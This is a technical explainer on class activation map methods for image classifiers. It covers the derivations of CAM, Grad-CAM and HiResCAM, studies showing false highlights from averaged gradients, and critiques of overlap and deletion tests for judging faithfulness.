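# The limits of class activation maps: averaging artefacts, intermediate layers and parameters

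## How a class activation map is computed

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap laid over an image that marks the parts that raised an image classifier's score for one chosen class. An image classifier is a program that scores each class in a fixed list and assigns the image to one of them. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to networks that the original could not handle.

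People mostly use class activation maps to check what a classifier bases its decisions on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses, but it did worse than expected on new images (82% correct). Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After the researchers balanced the set by gender, accuracy rose to 90%.

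### From image to class score

The classifiers are convolutional networks (CNNs), which take in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A CNN's first layer slides small filters over that grid. Each filter is a block of weights, say 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then usually replaces negative results with zero.

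Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, and the numbers are called activations. Below, A^k is the kth feature map and A^k_ij is its activation at position (i, j). The next layer slides its filters over the whole stack of feature maps to produce another stack, and so on through the network. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the weights and some added constants called biases. After training, the parameters stay the same for every image, while the activations depend on the image.

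Because the filters slide across their input, the top left corner of a feature map still corresponds roughly to the top left corner of the image. This correspondence is less precise in deeper layers, because each activation has a larger receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, and near the end of a deep network it can cover most of the image. The grids also get coarser, since some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, has a 14 by 14 grid.

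The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per class. The score for class c, written y^c, is the network's raw output before it converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of this score with respect to an activation, written ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij, measures how fast the score changes when that activation changes slightly. For example, if raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Standard software computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the network.

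### The original map

CAM needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its N positions:

F^k = (1/N) Σ_ij A^k_ij

One linear layer then computes the class score from these means, with a weight w^c_k for each pair of class and feature map and a bias b^c for each class:

y^c = Σ_k w^c_k F^k + b^c

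Zhou and colleagues applied the same weights to the feature maps before the averaging:

map^c_ij = Σ_k w^c_k A^k_ij

The justification takes two lines. Put the definition of F^k into the formula for the score and change the order of the sums:

y^c = (1/N) Σ_ij Σ_k w^c_k A^k_ij + b^c = (1/N) Σ_ij map^c_ij + b^c

So the mean of the map plus the bias exactly equals the class score. Each product w^c_k A^k_ij is the contribution of one activation, and the map adds up these contributions at each position. One can also read map^c_ij + b^c as a local class score, the score the last layer would give to position (i, j) on its own. The network's score for the image is the average of these local scores.

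A toy network with two feature maps, four positions, weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 shows the bookkeeping:

| Position | A^1 | A^2 | Map: 2 × A^1 − A^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

From the pooled values the score is 2 × 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. From the map it is 2 + 0.5, again 2.5. (Zhou and colleagues sum over positions where this account averages, which changes the map's link to the score only by the factor N. They also set the bias to zero, and report that it had little or no effect on accuracy.)

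In 2015 many popular networks lacked the required ending. GoogLeNet and Network in Network pooled their last feature maps, but AlexNet and VGG ended in fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every incoming activation. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, followed by pooling and a linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled images. The networks became less accurate. The share of images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

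To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum and compared it with boxes that people had drawn. An image counted as a success if any of five guesses had the right class and a good box. With some tuning of the box selection, their best network failed on 37.1% of test images, a striking result for a network trained without boxes. AlexNet, trained with human-drawn boxes, failed on 34.2%. This is evidence about localisation, meaning whether a map falls on the object a person has marked, and not about faithfulness, meaning whether a map shows what the network used. The support for CAM's faithfulness is the algebra above, which covers only the last layer.

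### Grad-CAM

A network with fully connected layers has no single weight w^c_k to multiply a feature map by. Grad-CAM uses gradients to make a substitute, so it needs no change to the network and no retraining. The steps are these:

1. Run the image through the network, choose a class c, and keep the feature maps A^k of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij at every position of every feature map.
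3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its N positions. The result is the channel weight: α^c_k = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up: Σ_k α^c_k A^k_ij.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Rescale the values to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in between grid points by interpolation.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want only the features that support the class. They argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes. In their tests on VGG-16, the top guess had the wrong class or a poor box for 59.65% of images with this step and 74.98% without it. The error fell slightly, to 58.19%, when they took the absolute value of every gradient, which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. They point out that most of the test images contain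 only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map for mixing classes up.

Steps 5 and 6 also break the exact link between the map and the class score. In the toy example, removing the negative values leaves a single 16 and raises the mean over the four positions from 2 to 4. Rescaling then turns the 16 into 1, and it would do the same to a peak of 0.16, so two finished heatmaps can't be used to tell which class had the higher score. Enlarging the map smooths its contours but adds no information to the 196 numbers of a 14 by 14 grid. In one case, the map made by Selvaraju and colleagues missed bicycles, whose frames are very thin, and they suspect the coarse grid was the cause.

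In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. There the score depends on A^k_ij only through the mean F^k, so the gradient is w^c_k/N at every position. Averaging N equal numbers changes nothing, and

α^c_k = w^c_k/N

Before negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by N, and rescaling removes that factor. The main text of the 2017 paper omits this factor, but its appendix includes it. In the toy network, the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the map is 4, −0.5, −1, −0.5. The result holds for GoogLeNet, and for ResNet and DenseNet, two later designs that end the same way, if the map is computed from the feature maps that enter the pooling step. For these networks, a Grad-CAM map of the last layer splits the score exactly, as CAM does, apart from the clipping and rescaling.

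The original VGG-16 does not fit this case, and its gradients within one channel can differ from position to position. Grad-CAM and CAM still had similar localisation errors. Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 had an error of 56.51% for the top prediction and 46.41% for the top five, compared with 57.20% and 45.14% for CAM on the retrained version.

Selvaraju and colleagues also claimed that Grad-CAM is faithful to the model. They covered patches of the image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 is full agreement. This supports ranking Grad-CAM above CAM, but even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak.

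### The family since 2017

Later methods mostly keep the weighted sum and change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, gives the common form as L^c = h(Σ_k α^c_k A^k), where h usually removes negative values. Score-CAM masks the image with a feature map and uses the resulting class score to set that map's weight. Ablation-CAM deletes the feature map and measures how the score changes. Both avoid gradients but need many runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. LayerCAM replaces the single weight per channel with the positive gradients at each position. Finer-CAM changes only the target, from the score of a class to the difference between that score and the score of a similar class.

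In their review, Eshghi and colleagues find the field moving away from explaining one score at one coarse layer, towards maps that combine several layers or compare classes, and towards transformers, which pass information between image patches and have no convolutional feature maps of the usual kind. They still rate Grad-CAM-style methods as the fastest and most convenient first check, but state that a heatmap "is not a complete explanation of a neural network". They find no weighting rule that guarantees faithfulness and fine resolution with little computation, and they complain that papers test their maps by incompatible protocols.

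### What the map averages and sums

A class activation map is computed for a single image, and another photograph of the same kind of cat gives a different map. It does not show the network's average behaviour in the sense of an average over a dataset. The formula contains no such average, though training on many images fixed the parameters. The map does simplify the network's computation on that one image, in three ways.

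Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a feature map over its N positions. In pooled networks this is harmless at the last layer, as shown above, but elsewhere it can make the map highlight places that the network did not use. Pooled networks also average over positions when they compute the score, whether or not anyone draws a map.

At each position, a class activation map shows only the weighted sum of the activations across all the feature maps. In the GoogLeNet version that Zhou and colleagues built, the last layer has 1,024 feature maps on a 14 by 14 grid, so the heatmap reduces 200,704 activations to 196 numbers.

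CAM and Grad-CAM both take the activations A^k_ij as given. Every earlier layer helped to produce them, but those layers' own activations and parameters don't appear in the weighted sum. Grad-CAM can also be applied to an earlier layer. In a revised text of 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues say that the technique can explain activations in any layer, and add that in their paper "we focus on explaining output layer decisions only". A footnote reports that the maps get worse at earlier layers. Even a good-looking map from an early layer shows only where that layer's activations bear on the score of class c, not what the layer computes.

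## Averaging gradients can mark places the network did not use

Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one channel weight, the average of the gradients over all positions. But the later layers of a network may treat those positions differently. In VGG-16, which has fully connected layers, the same feature can raise the score for a class near the top of the image, lower it in the middle and have no effect at the bottom. Averaging the gradients removes these differences.

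A network with one feature map, two positions and one linear layer without a bias can show the error. If the activations are (4, 4) and the weights are (3, −1), the class score is 3 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 8. In a linear layer the gradients equal the weights, so the channel weight is their average, 1, and the Grad-CAM map is (4, 4). The true contributions are (12, −4), so the map marks both positions equally strongly although the second one lowered the score. With weights (2, 0), the score and the map do not change, but the second position has no effect on the score.

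| Activations | Weights | Class score | Grad-CAM map | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (3, −1) | 8 | (4, 4) | (12, −4) |
| (4, 4) | (2, 0) | 8 | (4, 4) | (8, 0) |
| (0, 4) | (3, −1) | −4 | (0, 4) | (0, −4) |

In the last row, the only position that Grad-CAM marks is one that counted against the class.

In the first two rows, the Grad-CAM map adds up to the class score because the activations are equal. For one feature map with N positions, the contributions add up to the Grad-CAM total plus N times the covariance between weights and activations. This covariance is zero if either the weights or the activations are the same at every position. Only equal weights make the map itself correct, so a map can have the right total and still assign it to the wrong positions.

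### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this error and propose fixing it by leaving out the averaging. They observe that Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single channel weight before summing the maps, so the signs of the values in a map either all stay the same or all flip.

HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the products over the feature maps:

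HiResCAM^c_ij = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij

Despite the name, the grid is as coarse as Grad-CAM's. The computing cost is also the same.

Suppose now that the last feature maps go straight into one linear layer, with a weight w^c_k,ij for each feature map and position:

y^c = Σ_ij Σ_k w^c_k,ij A^k_ij + b^c

The gradient of the score with respect to A^k_ij is w^c_k,ij. Putting this into the definition of HiResCAM gives

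HiResCAM^c_ij = Σ_k w^c_k,ij A^k_ij

and therefore

y^c = Σ_ij HiResCAM^c_ij + b^c

The map splits the class score, apart from the bias, exactly among the positions. A position's value is positive if its activations raised the score and negative if they lowered it. Draelos and Carin prove this guarantee, and CAM's guarantee is the special case in which all positions of a feature map share one weight. For the two-position network, the map is (12, −4) with the first set of weights and (8, 0) with the second.

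The guarantee holds only if a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. If another layer with ReLU comes in between, a gradient describes only small changes around the current activations, and multiplying it by the full activation can misstate that activation's contribution to the score. Take the score max(0, A_1 + A_2 − 5) with both activations equal to 4. The score is 3 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives (4, 4), which adds up to 8. Setting either activation to zero lowers the score by 3, to 0. The map correctly gives the two positions equal values, but those values are no longer contributions to the score. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. For sensitive uses, they recommend CAM with a pooled network, or HiResCAM with a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

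The proof concerns positions in the last feature maps, which do not correspond exactly to places in the image. These maps have large receptive fields, so pixels some distance from a highlighted position may have contributed to the activations there.

### How much the maps differ in trained networks

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects from 20 classes. They trained on 7,087 images and evaluated on 1,449. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because with pooling both methods would have produced the same map.

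They first measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations that the network used. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 (sofa) to 3.03 (airplane) on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 (potted plant) to 2.80 (airplane) on the DenseNet variant. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class on both variants.

These zeros follow from how Draelos and Carin define the locations that the network used. They define them by the products of weights and activations, and in such a network HiResCAM consists of exactly those products. They would therefore have measured zero on any photographs, even with an untrained network. Their definition is reasonable, since setting an activation in a linear layer to zero lowers the score by exactly its weight times its value. Beyond the algebra, the measurement shows that Grad-CAM's error doesn't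 disappear in trained networks. The size of that error is harder to judge, because there is no reference value, such as the distance between the maps of two unrelated photographs.

In a second experiment, Draelos and Carin chose 250 pairs of an image and a class, and showed people the two maps from the ResNet variant side by side without saying which was which. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They answered three questions about each pair: which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother for all 20, and more focused for 18. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused on the object in 80% of cases and HiResCAM in 13%.

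Grad-CAM's map often looks better than HiResCAM's, even though it is less accurate. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted the plant, as if the network had recognised it from the plant alone. HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had also raised the score. A developer checking whether the network relied on the background would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the Grad-CAM map.

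Draelos and Carin also give examples from chest CT scans in which the mistake could matter to a doctor. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for the same network and scan. These are selected examples, so we can't estimate from them how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ.

In other cases the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM hardly matters. Some researchers turn the bytes of malicious programs into images and classify them with CNNs. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports near-identical maps from the two methods at the last layer and expects larger differences at intermediate layers. But in *Through the Static*, another study of malware images, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) used the heatmaps to hide the less important areas before retraining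 a classifier, and got better results with HiResCAM than with Grad-CAM. This is evidence that HiResCAM is more useful for that purpose, but only indirect evidence that its maps are more faithful.

Averaging the gradients does no harm at the last layer of ResNet and the many other networks that pool their feature maps, so switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM there gains nothing. The error matters for networks such as VGG-16, for custom designs that feed unpooled feature maps into a fully connected layer, and for maps from earlier layers.

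### Networks with regions that cannot affect the score

One way to test a map without relying on HiResCAM's own quantity is to build a network in which part of the image can't influence the score, so any highlight in that part is a mistake. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this both in theory and by experiment in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of V filters, ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image has no effect on the score, except near the boundary. The network is untrained. All filter values and all remaining weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected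 Grad-CAM value at position (i, j), after negative values are set to zero, satisfies

E[Grad-CAM_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after max pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the image patch under the filter. The right side is positive wherever that patch is not completely black, including in the half that can't affect the score.

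In the proof, the positive value comes from clipping. Each channel weight is an average of random weights with mean zero, so it is normally distributed around zero. For fixed filters, the weighted sum at each position is also normally distributed around zero, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Clipping sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. For a given unused position, Grad-CAM therefore produces a false highlight in about half of all such random networks. The calculation does not depend on whether the position lies in the upper or the lower half, so a used and an unused patch with the same pixels have the same expected value in the map.

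The proof requires more than 20 filters only because its last step uses a rough inequality. The exact expression before that step is positive for any number of filters. The restriction to untrained networks is more serious. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks often stay close to their starting values during training, but they name this restriction as the main limitation. They also defend the single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet. That defence is weak because a ResNet pools its feature maps before the linear layer, so nobody can set to zero the weights for the lower half alone.

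The researchers trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last feature maps have 14 rows. Throughout training, the researchers kept the weights from the lowest 9 rows to the first fully connected layer at zero. Tracing the receptive fields back to the image showed that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows could not influence any class score. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

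They then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they prompted an image generator for two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other, and cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the bottom 54 rows. The test is demanding because the lower animal in both sets should activate many of the same features as the upper one.

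The metric divides the square root of the summed squared map values in the bottom 54 rows by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows this ratio multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, rescaled with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
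| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strongly active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component of the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

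Each score is 100 times the square root of the bottom rows' share of the heatmap's squared values, so it is not a percentage of the heatmap. A uniform map would score 100 × √(54/224), or about 49, although the bottom rows make up only 24% of the image. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared values in those rows. Grad-CAM therefore does much better than a uniform map, but it still marks an area where the correct value is zero. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse than a uniform map. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a later short version by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, adds Opti-CAM, which searches for the best channel weights for each image. It scored 32.7 and 32.0.

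Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients, yet they make nearly the same error as Grad-CAM. The methods with false highlights all apply one weight to each whole feature map. XGrad-CAM's weight is meant to preserve each map's total contribution, but as in the two-position example, a correct total doesn't guarantee that the contributions appear in the right places.

HiResCAM scores 0 by construction. The weights leading out of the masked rows are zero, so the gradients there and their products with the activations are also zero. This holds even though the network has several fully connected layers and falls outside the guarantee. The score confirms that HiResCAM avoids this mistake, but it isn't independent evidence that the rest of its map is right.

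The test penalises a map for highlighting places that can't matter, but not for failing to mark places that do, so a map with a single bright spot at the top of the image would also score 0. HiResCAM itself can mark only the top 5 of the 14 grid rows, which correspond to the top 80 pixel rows. The activations in those grid rows have receptive fields that reach down to pixel row 170. Pixels between rows 80 and 170 can therefore influence the network's score, yet HiResCAM leaves almost all of that area blank. The map is accurate about the last layer, but it would mislead a reader who took it to show which parts of the photograph can affect the score.

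*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) applied the same idea to standard trained networks. Its DiFull test arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and processed each separately through the convolutional layers. Each photograph had its own classification head (the final layers that compute the scores), so the other three could not affect its scores. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. In one example, the Grad-CAM map for the class of the top left photograph also highlighted a butterfly at the bottom right. The networks tested included ResNet-152, which normally pools over the whole grid. When the pooling covers only one photograph, the gradients differ between positions and the error returns.

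Such tests prove that Grad-CAM can produce false highlights, but they use images and networks designed to provoke them. The score of 22.7 does not estimate Grad-CAM's error on a typical VGG-16, where few positions have weights of exactly zero. It does show a kind of error that other checks can miss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes a well-known test based on randomising a network's parameters.

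### Why overlap with the object is a poor measure of faithfulness

Draelos and Carin also evaluated the heatmaps in a more familiar way, by comparing them with the object in the picture. They turned each map into an outline by keeping the values above a threshold, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. Then they computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the outline and the true object divided by the total area that either covers. Grad-CAM scored higher, with 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant and 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant.

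These figures favour Grad-CAM on overlap, but overlap measures localisation rather than faithfulness, and a network can use something other than the object. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map should highlight the tracks, so its IoU with the train will be low. A method that always highlighted the main object would get an excellent IoU on every photograph, but would never expose a network that relies on tracks, water next to boats or a watermark. Finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making heatmaps. The same objection applies when people judge a map by how well it fits the object, since they are in effect estimating the overlap by eye.

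Some researchers control what is in the picture by placing photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the map falls on the right one. Rao and colleagues show that this test can still count a faithful map as wrong. In one of their grids, two photographs showed dogs of different breeds. A method that covers parts of the image and measures the change in score marked both dogs for the class of the first. After they disconnected the second dog from the score, the method marked only the first. The second dog had evidently raised the score through features that the breeds share, so the original map was faithful in marking both dogs.

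Localisation is still a good goal for other purposes, such as weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers want the full outline of an object but have only image labels for training. Classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts, so a map of what the network used often covers too little of the object. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread the highlight can therefore help, and Draelos and Carin suggest using it for this purpose while keeping HiResCAM for explanation. Grad-CAM's lead in overlap is small, though, and depends on the class. For birds on the DenseNet variant, HiResCAM had the higher IoU, at 31.4% compared with 25.4% for Grad-CAM.

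Draelos and Carin also propose using the IoU to study the network when a map is known to be faithful. From low IoUs, they infer that their networks made some use of background and related objects. But a network that recognises a cat from its ears alone would also produce a low IoU, without using any background. To tell these cases apart, one would have to measure how much of the map falls outside the object.

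### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests look more promising, because they use the network's output and need no human outlines. A deletion test replaces parts of an image one at a time, from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, and records the class score or probability at each step. If the heatmap marks the important parts, the curve should fall quickly and the area under it should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the parts with the highest values first, so a larger area is better.

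Both tests must replace the missing parts with something, and this choice can determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show this for a linear model in *Back to the Baseline*. Suppose a score is x_1 + 3x_2, with x_1 = 10 and x_2 = 1. Setting x_1 to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting x_2 to zero lowers it by 3. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives 10 and 3, which is the right order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to an input instead changes the score on average by 0.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2, so the gradients alone, 1 and 3, now give the right order. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input is optimal under deletion with zeros and the plain gradient is optimal under deletion with uniform noise.

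HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the activation at a chosen layer. With one linear layer after the feature maps, a deletion test that sets positions of those maps to zero would rank HiResCAM first by design. The contributions in the two-position example, (12, −4), also use zero as the baseline. Zero is a natural baseline after ReLU, where it means that the feature is absent, but others are possible.

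With real networks, an image full of black squares or noise is also unlike anything in the training data, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the image as much as the loss of information. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable across 11 replacements, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from the training data. They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image similar to the training data. Even after they replaced the whole image, the network often confidently predicted some class. They propose using an artificial image, optimised for each network so that the features just before the final layer are close to zero. This improves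 the trade-off, but every new network needs a new replacement image.

Rao and colleagues add that replacing a patch doesn't necessarily remove its influence, because the network can respond to the shape and position of the replacement. Setting weights to zero, as in DiFull and the masked VGG, does remove it. The patch-covering test that Selvaraju and colleagues used to argue that Grad-CAM is more faithful than CAM may have the same problem.

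In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM under several test designs. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Such a network passes information between image patches through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, the researchers treated the patches as grid positions. They also tested attention-based methods such as Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

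They removed patches in four ways: by replacing them with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the lowest brightness in the image, or by attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's computation. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
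| Dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.346 |
| Lowest brightness in image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| Bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

With the dark value, no method clearly beats a random order. The network's confidence drops quickly whichever patches one replaces, probably because the images become so unnatural. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that all the heatmaps were worthless. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both clearly beat a random order, and Grad-CAM beats HiResCAM by more than the statistical uncertainty. Grad-CAM also wins the insertion test with masking, by 0.637 to 0.583.

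Poolpol and colleagues then made versions of the gradient-based maps that don't depend on the class, so that they could compare them fairly with attention maps, which are the same for every class. They used absolute gradients and averaged the maps over the three classes. With these changes, HiResCAM scored better than Grad-CAM, with 0.421 against 0.475 for deletion and 0.568 against 0.528 for insertion. The network, the scans and the masking did not change.

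HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the last convolutional layer before a single linear layer. A transformer has no such layer, so the first comparison does not refute the guarantee. It does count against the assumption that HiResCAM is the more faithful choice everywhere, because separate gradients ranked the patches worse here than averaged ones did. The study covers one task with 116 test scans, and the network classified only 57% of them correctly. The paper also gives two different deletion values for GMAR, another method, under what appears to be the same test (0.412 and 0.445), so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

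## What pooling and summing hide in the last layer

In a network that pools its last feature maps, a class activation map splits the class score exactly among the positions. The map still omits much of what happens in that layer. It covers only one class, it sums all the features at each position, and the finished heatmap has no units.

### Averaging over positions

Suppose a pooled network with a 2 by 2 grid and no biases computes these local class scores for a photograph. Each is the score its last layer would give to one position alone.

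| Position | "Spider" | "Web" | Web minus spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Top right | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The network classifies the photograph as "web", although "spider" scores clearly higher at one position. The map for "web" has the same value everywhere, which is faithful because all four positions contributed equally to the score for "web". But the map doesn't show the spider, or that "spider" lost only because its evidence covers a quarter of the grid. If the network took the highest local score of each class instead of the mean, "spider" would win by 9 to 4.

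Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, describes pooling as a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a model trains on labelled bags of unlabelled items. The image is the bag, and the positions in the last feature maps are the items. Since the class score is the average of the local scores at these positions, a pooled classifier is equivalent to a multiple-instance model that scores every item and averages the scores. For any one class, the local scores are its CAM plus the bias, but Karjauv computes them for all classes at once and records which class scores highest at each position.

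A network trained with only one label per image can learn accurate local scores even when its accuracy on whole images is low. Karjauv tested this with artificial images, each containing three to five geometric symbols from 20 classes. The label named only one of the symbols, chosen at random, so even a network that recognises every symbol can expect to match the label only about 26% of the time (the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5). A ResNet-18 did about that well on whole images, but at positions on a symbol its highest-scoring class was correct in 94% of cases. A small vision transformer also reached 26% on whole images, but only 63% at the positions, and this figure fell to 35.5% with longer training.

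Karjauv also tested five networks pretrained on ImageNet, all with 7 by 7 grids, using boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The correct class scored highest in at least one grid cell overlapping a box in 93.7% to 94.8% of images, but accuracy on whole images was only 78.4% to 84.7%. For ResNet-50, the two figures were 94.3% and 80.3%, so in at least 14% of images the correct class scored highest in a cell overlapping a box but not for the image as a whole.

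The gap is wider on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of these images correctly, but the correct class had the highest score in at least one grid cell in 38.9% of them. Karjauv takes this to suggest that many of the failures arise in the averaging, even though the grid still contains evidence for the correct class.

These comparisons favour the grid, because its 49 cells allow up to 49 guesses, while ordinary accuracy allows one. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's five highest class scores included the correct class in 95.1% of images, so five guesses after pooling did slightly better than the cells on the object. On ImageNet-A, the figure was only 24.8%, which makes Karjauv's reading more plausible there. But ImageNet-A has no boxes, so the winning cell may not lie on the object. To interpret the 38.9%, one would need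 to know how often at least one cell picks a class that is not in the picture.

Most individual cells are also unreliable. ResNet-50 gave the correct class to only 33.7% of the cells on the object. It has no class for background, so it must give even a patch of empty sky one of its 1,000 labels. Karjauv tried to remove such labels by setting a threshold, with modest success. For ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN, one threshold lowered the share of images in which the model gave a background cell the object's class from 55.2% to 45.4%. It also lowered accuracy on the object's cells from 58.3% to 54.1%.

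The exact link between local scores and the class score holds only when a single linear layer follows pooling. When Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with three layers after pooling instead of one, its accuracy on whole images rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the accuracy of the cells on the object fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The larger classifier may rely on combinations of features from different places, which are available only after pooling.

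The pooling rule also affects what the network learns, so replacing the mean with another rule, such as the maximum, would not simply reveal the hidden evidence. Karjauv advises choosing the rule based on which failure one wants to avoid.

### Whether a cell describes the image beneath it

A local score describes the activations in one cell, but these may depend on distant parts of the image. Karjauv's occlusion tests measure this effect. The table gives the share of images in which the object's class had the highest score in at least one cell outside the boxes, first with the object visible and then with everything inside the boxes covered.

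| Network | Type | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT-B | Convolution and attention | 90.3% | 37.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 60.8% | 14.9% |

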